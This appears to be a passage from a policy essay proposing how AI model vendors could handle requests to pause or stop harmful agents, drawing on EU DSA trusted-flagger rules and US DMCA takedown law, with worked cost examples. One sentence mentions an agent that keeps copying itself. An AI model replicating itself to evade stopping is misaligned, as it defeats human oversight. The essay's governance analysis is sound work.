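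Police units often rely on those rules. Europol, the EU's police agency, referred 26,262 items to platforms in 2019. Platforms may refuse such referrals, but Appelman and Leerssen expect platforms to take them more seriously than reports from ordinary users. Critics fear that governments can use this influence to suppress lawful speech without going to court.

The same could happen with agents. Suppose a journalist uses an agent to collect public records about police misconduct, and a police unit tells the model vendor that the agent breaks the vendor's terms of use. The vendor could close the account before any judge considered the case, and the journalist might never learn who complained.

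One reply is that official recognition at least makes such influence visible. When Appelman and Leerssen were writing, YouTube required its trusted flaggers to sign confidentiality agreements and did not publish who they were or how often it agreed with them. DSA flaggers appear on a public list and publish a report every year. But Appelman and Leerssen point out that the DSA adds this system alongside private arrangements, which it does not regulate in the same way. They want platforms at least to tell users when a trusted flagger caused a removal.

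To separate flagging from the power to give orders, the draft guidelines also recommend that regulators refuse trusted flagger status to authorities that can order the removal of illegal content. A department of such an authority could still qualify if it was sufficiently autonomous and had no such power. eco doubts that platforms could reliably tell a department's notices from its parent authority's orders. The Global Network Initiative adds that a police unit without the power to give orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports. The digital-rights group EFF and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argue in joint comments that law enforcement should generally not have the status.

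None of the 90 trusted flaggers in November was a law enforcement body, but a Commission proposal from October would have Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek that status so that it could report posts by people smugglers. Frontex could also ask national authorities for removal orders. The EFF and 27 other organisations want the Commission to withdraw the plan (Gullo, 2026, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*). In a letter, they predict that platforms will treat the agency's notices as "proxy takedown orders".

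The Commission says its proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order. Frontex would have to persuade a national authority to issue the order, so the proposal may comply with the wording of the draft guidelines. But a platform that refused a notice from Frontex could expect an order about the same post, which would pressure it to comply with the notice.

Appelman and Leerssen are equally worried about private flaggers. They consider copyright owners the most influential, and cite evidence that some platforms remove whatever certain owners report and check it afterwards, if at all. Flaggers work to get content removed and usually have no duty to protect lawful speech. The platform can blame the flagger for a wrongful removal, but the user cannot hold the flagger accountable.

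eco replies that commercial flaggers have good reason to be accurate. A company that reports phishing sites for business clients would lose credibility with platforms, and perhaps its trusted status, if it sent too many false alarms. This is plausible if someone notices the false alarms and acts on them. But DAZN was an accredited reporter when it got Google Drive blocked in Italy, and the regulator's response was a warning.

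Appelman and Leerssen also suspect that some partnerships are mainly good publicity for platforms. In 2021, Facebook itself found 96.5% of the hate speech it removed, which left little for outsiders to contribute. In that year's review of an EU code of conduct on hate speech, trusted reporters sent 1,306 of 4,353 notices, and platforms were only slightly more likely to remove content after a trusted reporter's notice than after an ordinary user's. Appelman and Leerssen conclude that flagging single items "does not scale", and that the most influential outsiders instead supply files for platforms' automatic filters.

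An equivalent for agents would be a flagger that sends every vendor a description of a harmful agent's behaviour, so that software can halt any agent that matches it. That might be the only practical response to an agent that keeps copying itself. But a mistake in the description could stop harmless agents at every vendor at once.

### Who could flag agents

Several kinds of organisation that could flag problems with agents already have trusted flagger status under the DSA. CERT.LV, Latvia's computer emergency team, has it for cyber violence. The Estonian Banking Association, the Central Bank of Ireland and ABI Lab, an Italian banking research centre, are among those that have it for scams and fraud. These appointments show that regulators can accept such bodies, but not how well the bodies would deal with agents. CERT.LV's status would not cover an overloaded server unless the overload counted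 as cyber violence.

The table compares four kinds of candidate. Nobody has tested them in this role, so the entries are judgements based on the work these organisations normally do.

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Availability at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| National computer emergency team | Good for intrusions and floods of traffic, weaker for fraud | Usually has no stake in a vendor or operator, but may be close to the security services | Good if an officer is on duty, otherwise poor |
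| AI safety institute | Good for judging how a model behaves, but less used to tracing a customer's agent | May rely on laboratories for access to their models | Probably poor without extra staff |
| Large infrastructure provider | Good for analysing traffic and network addresses | Weak if it also sells models, hosts agents or competes with the vendor | Usually good |
| Bank | Good for suspicious payments and stolen accounts | Has its own losses at stake and may run agents itself | Often good for fraud, less so for other harm |

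A national emergency team looks like the best choice for the price agent. Its duty officer could inspect the bicycle-parts company's traffic records, arrange for a tracing string and contact the vendors. If the team can also order companies to disconnect a system, it should label every message as a request or an order.

A bank would be a better flagger for an agent making fraudulent payments. The vendor could accept the bank's evidence about the payments but still decide for itself whether the bank had identified the right agent. Infrastructure providers could give valuable evidence about a flood of traffic, but they should have to disclose any business interest in the agent, its operator or the vendor. An AI safety institute might be most useful afterwards, when it could audit other flaggers' requests and investigate unusual behaviour.

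The DSA's independence test would be too narrow for flaggers of AI agents, who should be independent of both vendors and the operator's competitors. Where that is impossible, as with a bank reporting its own losses, the vendor should at least know about the conflict of interest.

### What a good record justifies

In the earlier price-agent example, a check takes an hour, during which the flood costs the bicycle-parts company $800. Suppose one flagger's requests have been valid 95% of the time and another's 30%. If nothing else distinguishes their requests, the pause rule gives the following results.

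| Measure | Act first if p is above | Flagger with a 95% record | Flagger with a 30% record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to the company's server | 5% | Act first | Act first |
| Pause this instance | 56% | Act first | Check first |
| Suspend the account | 86% | Act first, but only if no narrower measure would work | Check first |

For a request from the more reliable flagger, pausing the agent immediately has an expected cost of $50, compared with $760 for leaving it running during the check. For the less reliable flagger, the expected costs are $700 for pausing and $240 for leaving it running. An immediate block has an expected cost of only $28 even for the less reliable flagger, so the difference between the two flaggers matters mainly when the vendor has no cheap, narrow measure.

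It also matters less when the possible harm is very large. For the agent that did $50,000 of damage an hour, the threshold for a pause was 8%, so the vendor should pause it on a request from either flagger.

A sender's record describes past requests, so the vendor should adjust its estimate as soon as it learns something about the current one. The quick log check described earlier passes 90% of valid requests and 10% of invalid ones. If a sender with a 30% record made 1,000 requests, 270 valid and 70 invalid ones would pass, so a request that passed would have a 79% chance of being valid. If the flagger with a 95% record made 1,000 requests, 95 valid and 45 invalid ones would fail, so a request that failed would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

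So after the quick check, the vendor should have more confidence in the less reliable sender's request than in the trusted flagger's. By these figures, it should still pause the agent in both cases. But some evidence should outweigh any sender's record. For example, if complete logs show that the accused agent never contacted the complainant's server, the vendor should refuse to pause it for flooding that server.

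### How to score a flagger when few requests are checked

The yearly reports under Article 22 would be a poor basis for scoring flaggers, because a platform's agreement does not prove that a notice was right. If a vendor paused every agent a flagger named without investigating, the flagger would have a 100% success rate even if some of its requests were wrong.

Counting only the mistakes that operators report is also misleading. An operator may not notice a short pause, or may not bother to contest it. The vendor should instead choose some uncontested requests at random and check them fully.

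Suppose a flagger sends 1,000 requests in a year. Operators contest 40, and the vendor finds that 24 of these were wrong. The vendor also checks a random 60 of the other 960 and finds that three, or 5%, were wrong. If that rate holds for all 960, 48 of them were wrong, which brings the total to 72 and means about 93% of the flagger's requests were valid. Counting only the errors that operators reported would give 98%. Pooling all 100 checked requests would give 73%, because contested requests are much more likely to be wrong and are overrepresented among those checked.

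The 93% is based on only 60 random checks, so the 95% confidence interval for the flagger's true rate runs from about 84% to 96%. The vendor could narrow this range by checking more requests, and should keep the relevant logs until it has decided which requests to audit.

New flaggers present a harder problem because a few correct requests prove little. A vendor could start with a cautious estimate and give it less weight as checks accumulate:

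score = (v + kq) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of requests checked at random, v is the number of those that were valid, q is the starting estimate, and k is the number of checks the starting estimate counts for. With q = 30% and k = 10, a flagger with 19 valid requests out of 20 checked would score 73%, enough for a pause in the price-agent example but not for an account suspension. With 190 valid requests out of 200 checked, it would score 92%, enough for both. A vendor could choose a higher starting estimate for a flagger that a regulator had examined carefully.

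A single score for each flagger may not be enough, because a flagger could be right that a server is overloaded but regularly blame the wrong agent, or name the right agent but ask for far too broad a stop. eco suggests that regulators could examine whether DSA applicants' notices are proportionate and go to the most appropriate provider. A vendor could score flaggers on the same points. It should also record the damage from mistakes, since some do much more harm than others. In the price-agent example, ten mistaken server blocks would cost the retailer $400, while one mistaken account suspension would cost it $5,000.

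A high minimum score could discourage requests that a vendor should act on under the pause rule. For example, if flaggers lost their status whenever fewer than 90% of their requests were valid, they might stop reporting agents that were only 30% likely to be causing enormous harm. The vendor could avoid this by asking flaggers to state how certain they are and judging them on the accuracy of those estimates. A flagger's 30% estimates should be right about three times in ten.

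### Why strangers need a way in

A vendor that always handled trusted flaggers first could leave a much more serious complaint waiting. If the vendor has one reviewer and each agent keeps doing harm until its check is finished, the reviewer can minimise total expected harm by starting with the request with the highest p × h / t, where p is the chance that the request is valid, h is the harm per hour and t is the time the check takes.

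Suppose a trusted flagger whose requests are valid 95% of the time reports that an agent is doing $500 of damage an hour, while a stranger whose request has a 30% chance of being valid reports one doing $50,000 an hour. The expected harm is $475 an hour for the flagger's request and $15,000 for the stranger's. If both checks take equally long, the reviewer should start with the stranger's. According to BVDW, the draft guidelines make a similar exception by calling for prompt action on the most severe and urgent cases, such as threats to life, whoever reports them.

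Strangers could exploit such a rule by exaggerating the damage. The reviewer should therefore judge the damage by the evidence, such as the number of requests in an attached traffic record, rather than by the sender's estimate.

An open route also protects people whom flaggers fail to help. A flagger may have no one on duty, or no expertise in the type of harm. Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* warns that flaggers can become targets of politically motivated attacks, which might make them avoid controversial cases. If the flagger is a bank whose own agent is causing the harm, the victim should not have to ask that bank to forward the complaint.

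Even with an open route, senders without a record may wait too long if flaggers' requests take up all the vendor's time. If 20 flaggers' requests are waiting and each takes 15 minutes, the bicycle-parts company would wait five hours and lose $4,000. If the vendor reserved every fourth check for senders without a record, and the company was first among them, it would wait 45 minutes and lose $600. The reserved checks would also let new senders build a record.

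Appelman and Leerssen suggest that trusted flaggers could act as helplines for victims if someone invests in their capacity. The bicycle-parts company could then call the national emergency team for help with the technical details. If nobody answered, it could still send its own request to the vendor.

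## Replies, restarts and penalties for false requests

Even a vendor that ranks stop requests well will sometimes pause an agent that did nothing wrong. The operator then needs a quick way to object, and the vendor has to decide when the agent can run again. The DMCA handles wrongly removed content through counter-notices, which people seldom use, and the DSA handles it through explanations and appeals.

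### How a counter-notice works

Under section 512(g) of the DMCA, in *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, a host that removes material after a complaint must promptly tell the user, who can reply with an objection under penalty of perjury. The reply must identify the material and its former location, and include the user's name, address, telephone number and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The host must then promptly send the complainant a copy. Unless the complainant sues, the host must restore the material ten to fourteen business days after receiving the reply.

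Complainants hardly ever sue after a counter-notice. According to YouTube, fewer than 1% of the counter-notices it received for the second half of 2023 led to a lawsuit, and the share was still below 1% in 2025.

The procedure does not cover every removal. Search engines do not have to offer it, so it did not apply to most of the 108 million requests from which Urban and colleagues drew their sample. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a host also need not tell the user when it removes material because the infringement was obvious rather than because someone complained. If the rules for agents had a similar gap, a vendor that paused an agent because of its own monitoring would not have to tell the retailer.

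### Why people rarely reply

Only one of the services and copyright owners that Urban and colleagues interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some large services that handled thousands of takedown notices received none.

Fear is one reason users don't reply. Most know little about copyright, the notices sound threatening, and a reply risks a lawsuit from a company with far more money. Users also have to give the complainant their name and address. One service described allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had complained about their ex-wives' pictures to try to get the women's current addresses. It suggested letting users accept legal responsibility through a proxy, without revealing their identity to the complainant.

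Delay is another reason, since some large services remove material within minutes, while a user who objects must wait at least ten business days to get it back. Many services' terms also let them leave the material offline, and some services worry that restoring it could make them liable.

Penney surveyed 1,296 people about hypothetical takedowns, according to the research review from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Only 34% said they would contest one they believed was wrong, and women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing. In the French survey, more than half of those with a blocked upload had challenged the latest block, so people may be more willing to object when they lose something they care about.

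Some counter-notices are false. One copyright owner told Urban and colleagues that it had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from its own administrative errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew it would not sue them there. The threat of a perjury charge does little to deter senders outside the court's reach.

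In the second half of 2023, uploaders contested 7.5% of removals requested through YouTube's public form, compared with 1.8% and 1.5% for two tools with restricted access. YouTube passed on 21.4% of the counter-notices and rejected 75.8%. Some of the rejected counter-notices lacked required details, and others gave invalid reasons, such as having credited the copyright owner.

YouTube also runs Content ID, an automatic system that compares uploads with copyright owners' files. It made just over a billion claims in those six months, and uploaders disputed about 0.4% of them. Uploaders won 66% of these disputes, either because the claimant gave up or because the claimant failed to answer within 30 days. Of those who lost, 94% did not appeal. Some uploaders may have thought an objection wasn't worth the effort, so the low dispute rate doesn't show that nearly all the claims were right.

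### Reasons and appeals under the DSA

Article 17 of the DSA requires a hosting service to explain any restriction it imposes because content is illegal or breaks its terms, even if nobody complained. This statement of reasons must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to appeal. To reduce the risk of exposing complainants, the service should name them only where strictly necessary.

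Under Article 20, an online platform must have qualified staff supervise its decisions on complaints and may not leave those decisions entirely to software. Both sides can use this process, whereas the DMCA's counter-notice is available only to the accused.

An outside body that hears a dispute under Article 21 should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the user loses, they don't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

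Like the trusted-flagger rules, Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms, so the retailer probably couldn't use them against its model vendor or host. Even if it could, ninety days would be far too long to wait for a restart, though it might be acceptable for deciding who should pay for a wrongful pause.

### An experiment on making appeals worthwhile

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Counter notice does not fix over removal online speech* (2017) criticised the European Commission for assuming that counter-notices could correct wrongful removals. *Why there is no due process online* (2019) suggests a possible remedy, letting users appeal to an outside body that charges platforms for their mistakes.

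In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (2022), Fiala and Husovec tested this idea with 148 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. They paired students as a "provider" and a "creator", although the instructions used neutral names and did not mention online content. The provider had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, and half the mazes did. A "yes" stood for removing the creator's content and a "no" for leaving it up. The creator had 30 seconds to study the same maze.

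Both students started each round with ten tokens. A removal cost the creator four tokens. The provider lost nothing directly by removing content wrongly, but each item it wrongly left up added ten percentage points to its risk of losing all its earnings from a set of five rounds. The creator could pay two tokens to object, but the objection had only a 25% chance of taking effect and allowing the provider to reconsider.

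In the second half of the experiment, some pairs also had access to a dispute body. If the objection failed, the creator could pay five tokens for a ruling, which was always correct. A creator who won recovered the four tokens and received eight more in compensation, while the provider covered the creator's fee and paid the body. The creator spent seven tokens in total for a chance to gain twelve. If we ignore the chance that the provider would give way first, seeking a ruling was worthwhile only if the creator had more than a 58% chance of winning.

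The table compares the last 15 rounds.

| Result | Without a dispute body | With a dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Provider first removed content wrongly | 30% of decisions | 19% |
| Provider first left content up wrongly | 12% of decisions | 18% |
| Removals that creators contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Provider's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
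| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Without a dispute body, providers learned that removing content was safer, and creators learned that objecting was useless. The providers' share of wrong decisions rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last.

When a dispute body was available, creators took 90 of 97 possible cases to it and won 58. These rulings produced most of the improvement. Providers' accuracy rose from 61% to 74% on easy mazes but did not improve on hard ones, and their total first-stage mistakes did not fall significantly. A vendor's night staff might also become more careful with clear cases but still need someone else to correct their mistakes on difficult ones.

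Unlike real dispute bodies, the one in the experiment made no mistakes, and the participants were students solving mazes rather than companies facing lawsuits. The experiment also left out complainants. The share of content that providers wrongly left up rose from 12% to 18%, just short of statistical significance, and creators had little reason to contest those decisions. Most of the remaining mistakes were therefore probably decisions to leave up content that should have been removed. The equivalent for agents would be leaving harmful ones running, so a dispute body would need to hear from affected parties as well as operators.

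Fiala and Husovec saw the Commission's original DSA proposal, which made dispute bodies' rulings binding, as a version of their mechanism. The final law made the rulings non-binding, so the experiment supports the DSA's dispute bodies only to the extent that platforms follow the rulings.

### Penalties for false complaints

Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, someone who knowingly makes a materially false claim of infringement must pay for the damage it causes, including legal fees. The same applies to a false counter-notice. The injured person can recover only if the host relied on the false claim when it removed or restored the material.

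*Lenz v. Universal* shows why this penalty is weak. In 2007, Universal Music had YouTube remove a mother's short video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But, as Urban and colleagues explain, the court looked only at what the sender actually believed. A careless sender can therefore escape liability if their mistaken belief was sincere.

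Goldman points out in *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!* that when victims of false takedown notices sue, they seldom have evidence of what the sender believed. The Lenz case ended in a confidential settlement. Goldman knew of only one win in a contested case, which led to $125,000 in damages in 2004, until a second claimant won after a three-day trial. He argues that section 512(f) leaves victims worse off because it overrides state laws that might have helped them.

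Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to act against misuse without waiting for a lawsuit. They must warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing their notices for a reasonable time. The same rule covers people who frequently send manifestly unfounded complaints about the platforms' decisions. Before suspending anyone, platforms must consider the number and share of unfounded submissions, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, the person's intent.

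This approach also deals with false requests that fail. Suppose someone sends a model vendor 1,000 false stop requests, and the vendor spends 15 minutes checking each one before refusing it. The vendor has lost 250 hours of work but would recover nothing under a rule like section 512(f), because it never relied on the requests.

However, a suspended sender can return under another name. YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, and lists impersonators among common offenders. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) warns that bad actors increasingly use AI to exploit the DMCA and the DSA. A vendor would need to link each suspension to a verified person or company, because otherwise software could invent new complainants.

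### Operators with repeated complaints

Section 512(i) of the DMCA denies safe harbor to a service that has no policy for closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances", but it defines neither term. Urban and colleagues found that most services gave users a strike for each notice and closed the account after a certain number. One service suspended users' posting rights after the second notice. A valid counter-notice usually removed a strike. One service noticed that users often ignored the first two strikes but responded to the third because it put their accounts at risk.

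Some services had more flexible rules. Pinterest let complainants request a removal without a strike. On YouTube, a strike could expire if the user completed an online copyright course and received no more strikes for six months.

A three-strike system that counts every complaint would be dangerous for agents, because a rival could get a retailer's account closed by sending three false ones. The DMCA's rule for universities is better. A university can lose a special protection if it receives more than two notices in three years about the same teacher or graduate student, but knowingly false notices do not count.

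A vendor should count only the stop requests it has confirmed and compare their number with the amount of activity on the account, much as the share of bad submissions counts under Article 23. Three confirmed floods in a year may justify closing one shop's account, but not the account of a software company that runs agents for 300 shops. A strike should eventually expire if the retailer has corrected the setting that caused the flood.

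### From a pause to a restart

Neither law includes a procedure for restarting agents, but parts of both can be adapted. Suppose the model vendor pauses the retailer's price agent at 02:41. The vendor could immediately send the retailer the following statement by text message and email.

| Part | Statement to the retailer |
|---|---|
| What we did | At 02:41 (UTC−4) on 6 October 2026, we paused one session of your price agent. Your other agents are still running. |
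| Why | A shop reports that your agent is overloading its server. Our logs show the agent collecting a tracing string from that server at 02:21:12, and requesting the same prices again and again. |
| Who decided | Software found the session, and an employee approved the pause. |
| Unfinished work | The agent was not changing any records when we paused it. |
| When the pause ends | At 06:41, unless we confirm the complaint and renew it. |
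| How to reply | Call us at any time. Tell us if we have the wrong agent, or what you have changed to prevent another flood. |
| Records | We have saved the session's logs, and you can download them. Please keep your own. |

The retailer should not have to swear an oath or give the bicycle-parts company an address, since the vendor already knows its customer. A short explanation would be enough, perhaps with a log showing how many requests the agent sent. The vendor should answer the retailer's reply within an hour. If the retailer's owner is asleep until seven, his silence should not count as an admission.

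The time limit protects operators who do not reply. Content ID similarly lets a disputed claim lapse if the claimant does not respond. For the price agent, the vendor would have four hours to check the complaint and ask the bicycle-parts company whether the flood had stopped. It could not leave the agent paused just because nobody had followed up on the case.

But an automatic restart could bring back the flood, because the retailer's setting would still be wrong at 06:41. If the vendor has confirmed the complaint, it should renew the pause until the retailer fixes the setting. If it hasn't finished checking, it could restart the agent at one request a second, provided it can enforce that limit. When even a limited restart might cause severe harm, the vendor should apply the pause rule again, using whatever it has learned.

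The owner can correct the setting after he wakes up. The vendor could let the agent restart if it waits longer before repeating a request, first checks which prices it already has, and has a contact who will answer at night. The vendor could watch the agent's traffic for the first hour and pause it again if the flood returns. The vendor should also tell the bicycle-parts company when the agent will restart. These conditions should address the actual fault and end after a period without further trouble.

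If the vendor paused the wrong agent, it should restart the agent without conditions as soon as it discovers the mistake. The operator may still need to check for half-finished work first.

The retailer might need the logs to prove that its agent was harmless, and the bicycle-parts company might need them to prove its losses. The vendor should therefore keep the relevant records until the deadline for any dispute has passed, even if it normally agrees to store nothing for the customer. It does not have to give either company the other's confidential data. A court or dispute body could examine both sets of logs and disclose only what the case requires.

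### Who should pay for a wrongful stop

Compensation would encourage vendors to check requests properly. In the earlier price-agent example, a vendor liable only for the harm it failed to stop would halt the agent even if a complaint had little more than a 0.25% chance of being true. If the vendor also had to pay the retailer $1,000 for a wrongful stop, that threshold would rise to about 20%, almost exactly the same as under the pause rule.

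If a vendor would owe nothing for ignoring a true complaint, having to pay for wrongful stops would give it even more reason to leave every agent running. A legislature that wanted vendors to compensate operators for wrongful stops would therefore also have to give vendors a reason to stop harmful agents.

Even generous compensation would have little effect if operators had to follow a long procedure to claim it. A vendor could automatically credit the customer's account for small losses and leave larger claims to a court or dispute body. One possible model is the Copyright Claims Board, which the U.S. Copyright Office describes as a cheaper alternative to federal court for disputes of up to $30,000. But taking part is voluntary, so a similar board for agents might never hear claims against the least cooperative vendors.

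### Whether penalties would silence victims

The rules could also require the sender to pay for a mistaken request. This would deter false complaints, but it might also deter victims who are not certain which agent is harming them. Suppose the bicycle-parts company expects to lose $4,000 by morning and is 70% sure that it has identified the right agent. The expected benefit of its request is $2,800. If it had to pay the retailer's $1,000 loss when mistaken, the expected penalty would be $300, so it would still send the request. With a fixed penalty of $20,000, the expected penalty would be $6,000, so the company would do better not to send it.

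A smaller shop that stood to lose only $200 would have an expected benefit of $140, so it would not risk a $1,000 penalty either. But if it asked the vendor only to block the agent from its server, a mistake would cost the retailer $40 and the expected penalty would be $12. Penalties based on actual damage therefore encourage people to ask for the narrowest measure that will help.

These calculations assume that victims know the possible penalty and weigh it calmly against their losses. The evidence on counter-notices suggests that many people with good objections stay silent when a legal document frightens them. The threat of a penalty would probably also frighten someone whose business is under attack. Honest mistakes should therefore usually carry no penalty, particularly if the vendor could have detected them in its own logs.

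The *Lenz* rule protects careless senders too much. A better standard for stop requests would also penalize recklessness, such as accusing an agent of flooding a server without checking the server's traffic records. A court could judge recklessness more easily than a sender's private beliefs, because the sender would have described their evidence in the request. Companies that send requests automatically or complain about competitors could have to meet a stricter standard of care than someone who sends a single request.

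Someone suspended for sending false complaints can later become a real victim. A vendor could stop reviewing requests that person sends directly but still accept one sent on their behalf by a national computer emergency team that had examined the evidence.

### What a public record should hold

Much of what researchers know about mistaken takedown notices comes from the Lumen archive. Holland and Bavitz (2019), writing for Lumen, explain that no law required companies to publish the removal requests they received, so companies contributed voluntarily and chose which types of notice and which details to share. Erickson and Kretschmer reviewed the research on takedowns and want new laws to require reporting so that better data become available.

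The DSA requires online platforms, except the smallest, to send their statements of reasons for restricting content to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to compare the grounds that platforms give and how often they say they used automated tools. But the database does not hold the content itself, so an outsider usually cannot tell whether a decision was right. It also leaves out notices that a platform refused or ignored, because those did not lead to a restriction.

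Researchers can sometimes manage without a company's records. Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music video parodies for four years and found that 40.8% had disappeared, which they could do because anyone can see whether a video is still online. A paused agent looks much like one that has finished its task from the outside, so a public record would matter even more for stop requests.

Each entry could include the following.

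| What to record | What it would help researchers find out |
|---|---|
| When the request arrived, and when the vendor answered it, acted on it and restarted the agent | How long harm and wrongful pauses last |
| The type of harm and the evidence supplied | Which evidence best predicts a valid request |
| The measure requested and the measure taken | How often vendors stop more than necessary |
| The outcome, including refusals and unanswered requests | Whether vendors ignore real victims |
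| A code for each sender, and whether software sent the request | Whether a few senders cause most of the errors |
| The operator's reply and both sides' estimated losses | How much damage each kind of mistake does |
| The result of any later audit | How often the original decision was wrong |

The public version should leave out names, network addresses and details of security flaws, and appear only after a delay. Otherwise, attackers could learn which servers are vulnerable, and victims might avoid complaining to keep an incident private. Approved researchers could examine the full records under a duty of confidentiality. Reporting would need to be compulsory, because a vendor that ignored most requests would have little reason to volunteer its figures.
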